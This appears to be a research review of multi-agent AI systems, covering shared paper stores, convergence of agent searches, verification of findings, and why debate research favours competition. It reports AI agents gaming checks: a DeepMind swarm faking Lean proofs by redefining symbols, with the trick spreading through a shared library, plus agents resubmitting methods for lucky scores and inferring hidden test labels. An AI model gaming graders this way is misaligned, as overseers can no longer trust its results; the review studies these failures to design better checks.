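|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with no special method | 70.2 |
| One laboratory, no access to earlier agent papers | 73.8 |
| One laboratory, reading its own earlier papers | 78.2 |
| Three further single-laboratory runs, average | 77.4 |
| Three laboratories sharing papers, average | 78.7 |
| Three laboratories sharing papers, best | 79.8 |

Access to earlier papers improved a single laboratory's results by more than four points. However, the laboratory without access couldn't read its own papers either, so this comparison mainly shows the benefit of memory, which a single agent could also get by keeping good notes.

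Over three runs of each kind, the laboratories that shared papers with one another averaged 78.7 per cent and those that worked alone averaged 77.4, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500. Sharing added little to each laboratory's costs, but running three laboratories cost 280 dollars instead of 92 for one. The three together reached 76.2 per cent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If the seven papers are a count per laboratory, the three had written about 21 between them, so they reached that score sooner but needed almost as many papers.

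All these scores are also the best of many attempts on the same 500 problems, so luck inflates them. The single laboratory's best method, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, combines several lines of reasoning, much like self-consistency, so part of its lead over the 70.2 per cent baseline may come from extra computation.

The more recent *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a team of research agents with and without a shared forum. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults out of small models. After each experiment, the harness posted the result and code to the forum and updated a leaderboard. For one fault, sycophancy (the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs), agents with the forum closed 23.3 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, compared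 with 17.1 per cent for agents without it.

The researchers ran each condition only once, and say that repeated runs of the same condition vary by more than the six-point gain from the forum. Agents with the forum but no internet access closed 29.4 per cent of the gap, six points more than agents with both. Losing internet access probably didn't help, so chance could explain that difference and the gain from the forum too.

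### When agents search alike

Sharing findings can stop agents from repeating one another's work, but it can also lead them all to the same idea. Copies of a model tend to make similar choices even when they could divide up the possibilities. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half built either ray tracers, which draw scenes by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

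Researchers can track this by sorting the agents' methods into families and calculating the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of recent methods in each family. If eight families are equally common, H is 3 bits. If every method belongs to one family, H is zero.

Wen and colleagues used this measure to evaluate nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Every team could share findings, so this success doesn't show what sharing contributed.

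Agents without assigned directions quickly concentrated on a few approaches. When each agent started with a different research direction, the team explored more widely, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The comparison used one team of nine agents per setting.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no such benefit in their work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into accepting harmful requests. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The unguided teams finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. Teams with different ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. All the teams ended near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the latest eleven methods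 belong to the same family.

One possible explanation is that Wen and colleagues gave agents broad directions, while Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave them detailed proposals that they could abandon. Wen and colleagues also found in their development runs that detailed ideas written in advance worked badly. The tasks may matter too, because if one family of methods is the best, agents save effort by converging on it. A designer who wants variety will probably have to maintain it throughout the search, since the variety created by different starting points alone may not last.

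Neither study measured entropy with the forum turned off. The agents may have converged because they read one another's results, or because copies of the same model would have made the same choices anyway.

### When a bad method spreads

A shared store can spread mistakes as easily as good ideas. Google DeepMind researchers saw this happen in an experiment described in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). According to tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could use a public board and private messages. The system added each proof that the automatic grader accepted to a library that all the agents could read.

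The prompt prohibited cheating, and the grader checked that the text of each statement was unchanged and that the file compiled. But an agent could still cheat by redefining the symbols in the statement. Similarly, someone could make "2 + 2 = 5" true by redefining the equals sign so that it holds between any two numbers.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems in about an hour when one of them found this trick. Its false proofs entered the library, where other agents looking for techniques copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the other 34 problems. Each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a proof, so an honest agent still working on a problem could lose it to one that cheated with far less effort.

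Nine of the agents used the trick readily, and five more used it after hesitating. One of these five saw that the grader was accepting other agents' false proofs and decided that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". The library had therefore spread the trick and shown that nobody was enforcing the rule.

Another 24 agents objected. Some examined the proofs, warned their peers or reported the fault, and one refused to continue until the organisers acted. But they could not remove false proofs from the library, and nobody read their complaints during the run. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the trick.

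In passages that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 472*, the DeepMind researchers argue that agents need ways to settle disputes and impose graduated penalties. They also note that the open library and message board let honest agents discover the fraud. Cutting off communication might have slowed the spread but would also have made the cheating harder to detect.

The experiment did not test either remedy. It also had no comparison group without a library, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from sharing. A single agent that knew the trick could in principle have claimed all 34 problems. A better grader would have stopped this particular method, and several agents suggested checking that each proof matched the original statement. Independent runs showed the same split between agents that cheated and agents that objected, but all the agents were copies of one model.

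In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a similar pattern in security incidents, where agents picked up exploits from one another's messages.

Errors can also enter a store when no agent is trying to cheat. In Schmidgall and Moor's system, a step that repaired faulty code sometimes deleted the central part of a method or made the program print random accuracy figures. Some papers reported results that did not match their experiments. The researchers checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. An agent that reads such a paper without this check may base its next experiment on a result that no experiment produced.

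### What to post, who checks it and when to separate agents

A useful post gives other agents enough information to check the claim. For an experiment, that means the result, the code, the data and the number of attempts. Failed attempts are also worth posting, so that other agents don't repeat them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had each agent describe its method before seeing the score, so that it could not adjust the explanation to fit the result. In a shared program, agents should post the lines they intend to edit and the interfaces and values that other parts of the code will depend on.

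Someone other than the author should check a finding before it enters the store. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's system, one monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts and another checked that the written description matched it. Any later change to the code required new approval. A scan after the runs still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A designer can reduce this problem by rerunning the leading methods with new random seeds before other agents build on them.

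The final test should use data that the agents have never been able to score against, because agents that can query a leaderboard without limit can work out some of the hidden test labels. Wen and colleagues' agents did this by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up.

Checks will miss some errors, so agents also need a way to dispute an entry. A person or program that can withdraw entries must read these disputes while the work is still going on. If each entry lists the earlier findings it relies on, the harness can flag everything that depends on a withdrawn entry.

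How long to keep agents apart depends on the work. Agents writing connected parts of a program need to agree on interfaces from the start. Agents looking for flaws or new methods can search separately first and share their results later, which keeps their approaches varied and makes agreement between them stronger evidence. Meanwhile, they can share practical information, such as reports of a broken tool or a fault in the grader, without seeing which method is in the lead.

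A designer can also keep a few agents isolated throughout. If the isolated agents regularly find valid results that the connected agents miss, as in Anthropic's search for flaws, the team should probably share less or assign its members to different areas. If they mostly repeat what the others have found, their budget may be better used on the shared search.

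## Whether non-competitive and hybrid designs are under-studied, and why

Chen and colleagues describe competitive and consensus-seeking debate as the two main lines of debate research and present their own protocol as the first collaborative one. Whether researchers neglect non-competitive designs more generally depends on how one classifies debate and which papers one counts.

### Where surveys put debate

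Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, list debate and strategic games as examples of competition. Yan and colleagues treat debate as a form of cooperation in which agents criticise one another to reach a better shared answer. Guo and colleagues put debate in a category separate from both.

The number of competitive designs depends on how debate is classified. Guo and colleagues list 11 works on problem solving, of which seven are cooperative, three use debate and one combines the two. Four of the 11 have a competitive element if debate counts as competition, and none does if it counts as cooperation.

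Tran and colleagues also apply the word "competition" to agents that only criticise. They describe the explainer and critic in LEGO, a system for explaining causes, as competitors, although the critic gives feedback to improve the explainer's drafts and neither agent wins anything. They treat two agents debating before a judge as competing with each other and cooperating with the judge, and by that standard almost any debate with a judge mixes competition and cooperation.

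### Counting the papers

Chen and colleagues list 20 works on debate, 13 of which propose or test a particular kind of debate. Most of these, nine, are competitive, while three are consensus-seeking and one, their own, is collaborative. The other seven works are five benchmarking studies, an application and a communication protocol.

However, a list of debate papers is a biased sample, because it omits agents that only share knowledge. The review by Motger and colleagues explicitly excludes systems whose agents do separate parts of a job and simply pass information along, so its 141 studies can't show how common such systems are. Even within that review, competition is not obviously the norm. The agents settle the answer collectively in 52.3 per cent of the approaches, and a judge decides in 39.1 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to how common competition is, since a debate can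 have a judge without being competitive.

Surveys of multi-agent systems in general give the opposite picture:

| List | Competitive | Cooperative or consensus-seeking | Mixed or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 20 debate works | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Yan and colleagues, 68 systems | 4 | 49 | 15 |
| Guo and colleagues, 11 problem-solving works | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Tran and colleagues, 16 examples (LEGO counted twice) | 5 | 10 | 2 |

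Yan and colleagues list four competitive systems, which concern games, the evasion of social media rules, debating against humans and writing poetry. None of them has agents defend opposite answers to help a judge find the truth. Yan and colleagues call for more research on competition, while Tran and colleagues remark that few studies explore in depth what they call "coopetition", a blend of competition and cooperation.

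Many well-known cooperative systems assign roles to their agents. Tran and colleagues describe MetaGPT, which organises agents like an assembly line and writes human working procedures into their prompts, and CAMEL, in which one agent plays a user and another an assistant. Commercial products use similar designs. Anthropic's Claude Research, discussed in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), gives different parts of a question to different agents. It beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

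So non-competitive designs are not rare. But a cooperative aim doesn't guarantee that agents pool what they know. Yan and colleagues mark only six of their systems as using a shared blackboard, although agents can also share facts in ordinary messages. Not all of the 15 "mixed" systems combine shared aims with criticism, either. Some are social simulations or political negotiations.

### The comparison that is missing

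Few experiments keep the models, task and cost fixed and change only the agents' aim. Researchers need such experiments to learn how cooperative systems compare with competitive ones, however many cooperative systems they build.

Motger and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2025, classify debates by participants, interaction and how agents reach a decision. They have no separate entry for the aim; the closest is "stance", the position an agent must defend. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes a lack of direct comparisons and suggests recording agents' instructions separately from their profiles and connections, since a command such as "hold divergent views" belongs to neither. If papers don't report the aim as a separate choice, reviewers can't work out its effect by comparing those papers.

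Chen and colleagues come close to the missing comparison, but their competitive and collaborative prompts differ in more than the aim. They removed one difference by giving the competitive protocol the gate used in collaboration, which skips the debate when the first answers match. The competitive protocol's results improved but were still worse than collaboration's for every pair of models. The quotation checks, self-audits and other instructions still differed.

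A cleaner experiment would change only how the prompts define success for the agents: the judge picks their answer, their answers match, or the judge's answer is correct. It would also need more than 1,000 questions per version to reliably detect a five-point difference, if accuracy is around 75 per cent and each version uses separate questions. Using the same questions in every version would reduce that number, but the 140 maths problems in RealMistake would probably still be too few.

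### Debate as a tool for oversight

The best-documented reason for the number of competitive debate papers is that most of them come from research on supervising AI. Chen and colleagues list nine competitive works, and eight belong to that field. These include Irving and colleagues' original proposal, two later attempts to refine it, a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) and experiments with human or model judges. The ninth uses debate to encourage more varied reasoning.

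Researchers who study oversight want to know whether a judge can find the truth when a capable debater argues for a falsehood. They need opposition because they are testing a safeguard, not looking for the best way to organise a team. This explains why competition is prominent in the debate literature, but not why so few researchers compare it with other aims.

### Tasks and teams with little to share

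Motger and colleagues found that most debate studies use benchmarks in general knowledge, maths or formal reasoning, where researchers can easily check answers and measure gains. Tillmann also found that most papers define problem-solving as producing an answer that matches a benchmark's reference answer.

A test with a single right answer can still measure knowledge sharing, as hidden-profile tasks do. But agents usually all see the whole question, so none has a private fact to contribute. Agents could consult outside sources during the debate in only 6.0 per cent of the approaches Motger and colleagues reviewed. Sharing facts can do little to help when agents have so little separate information. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that this has discouraged researchers from studying knowledge sharing.

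According to Yan and colleagues, leaderboards mostly report individual agents' accuracy or reward and rarely measure coordination, communication overhead or resistance to deceptive messages. A high score may therefore come from strong individual agents rather than good communication.

Teams also tend to consist of copies of the same model. In 81.5 per cent of the approaches covered by Motger and colleagues, all agents in a debate ran on one model, while 27.8 per cent mixed models (some studies did both). Copies with the same prompt have little to disagree about, so assigning them opposite positions is an easy way to create disagreement. Motger and colleagues call this practical but warn that it may impose a conflict the task doesn't need.

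The numbers are documented, but the claim that using copies of the same model led researchers towards competition is conjecture, and a weak explanation. Du and colleagues had copies seek consensus, and copies can share knowledge if each one receives different documents.

### Credit for a shared fact

Another possible reason is ease of scoring. A harness can record which debater the judge picked without access to the right answer, but it can score agreement just as easily by comparing two answers. Ease of scoring could therefore explain, at most, why knowledge sharing gets less attention than the other two structures, and the surveys contain no evidence that it influenced what researchers studied.

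Crediting a shared fact is much harder. In the earlier warehouse example, agents A and B each hold one of two notes, and the question is whether the notes disagree. Suppose A reports first. Under the truth-seeking payoff defined by Chen and colleagues, A earns nothing, because one note alone leaves the odds even:

I(Y; A's message) = 0 bits

I(Y; B's message | A's message) = 1 bit

B earns the whole reward because it speaks second, although both facts were necessary. If the reward instead measured how much information the group would lose without each message, A and B would earn one bit each, although the group gained only one bit in total. That rule also fails when both agents report the same decisive fact, because removing either message alone loses no information and so neither agent earns anything.

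One solution is to average each agent's contribution over every possible speaking order, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Each agent then earns half a bit in both cases. But with ten messages, the designer would have to estimate what the group would know from each of the 1,024 possible subsets, and would still need questions with known answers.

The difficulty of assigning credit to individual agents is well established, and Yan and colleagues recall that researchers developed several methods for doing so in older multi-agent systems that learned by trial and error. Whether this difficulty has influenced the study of language-model agents is conjecture. It is a serious obstacle to training agents to share, but an experiment that only prompts agents doesn't need to divide the credit, because researchers can measure whether the group's answer is right.

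### Models trained to work alone

Tran and colleagues say that language models are not inherently designed or trained to communicate with one another, and Chen and colleagues say that training mostly uses single-agent objectives. In one example from Epoch AI, Anthropic compensated in 2025 with prompts for Claude Research that assigned roles, such as searching and handling citations, and specified how many agents to start.

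Epoch AI expected such instructions to become unnecessary, just as better training had removed the need to tell models to think step by step. It predicted that within a year or two, leading laboratories might announce models explicitly trained to coordinate. This forecast is not evidence that such training has happened. Mythos 5's high score on Anthropic's hidden-profile test would be consistent with such training, but could also come from a general improvement in ability.

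Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. They argue that developers train and test models as if the world did not react to them. A model first learns from a fixed collection of text, then from a frozen reward model, and is finally tested on fixed benchmarks. None of these adapts to the model, as a colleague or rival would.

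Trivedi and colleagues begin by imagining competing booking systems that reserve restaurant tables they may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants, even though every system has done its own job well. They use "cooperation" for the process by which people, institutions and AI systems settle on good arrangements and avoid bad ones like this. That process can include competition, so their argument is not specifically about sharing facts.

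Some researchers want tests in which the other participants adapt strategically to the model. These would complement experiments such as Yadav and colleagues', where the harness automated one side of the exchange. A scripted partner makes it easier to find out why an agent fails, but an adaptive one is closer to what the agent will meet in use.

Single-agent training is therefore a plausible reason why agents communicate badly, but the paper doesn't measure its effect. It is even less convincing as an explanation for why researchers would study competition more than cooperation. A model trained alone has practised neither, so the training should hold back both competitive and cooperative groups. It could have contributed indirectly if poor early results discouraged researchers from studying cooperation further, but this is conjecture.

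### What recent work has changed

Research on knowledge sharing has grown quickly since the period these surveys cover. HiddenBench appeared in 2025. In 2026, Yadav and colleagues tested whether agents answer requests for information, Davidson and colleagues split a maze between two agents, and Babu and colleagues tried to prevent early agreement on hidden profiles. Tasks with private information are therefore much less scarce than they were.

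Some recent experiments also vary agents' instructions or incentives while keeping the task fixed. Yadav and colleagues added a bonus for sharing but had no competitive version. Qian compared friendly with hostile instructions, but used opinion questions that had no right answers.

Researchers still know little about how an instruction to win affects agents that hold different facts. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both debaters had read the story but the judge had not, so either debater could reveal what the other left out. If only one debater has a fact and leaves it out, its rival can't reveal it. The adversarial test on HiddenBench is closer to this situation, but it covered only three tasks and didn't give any agent an answer to defend.
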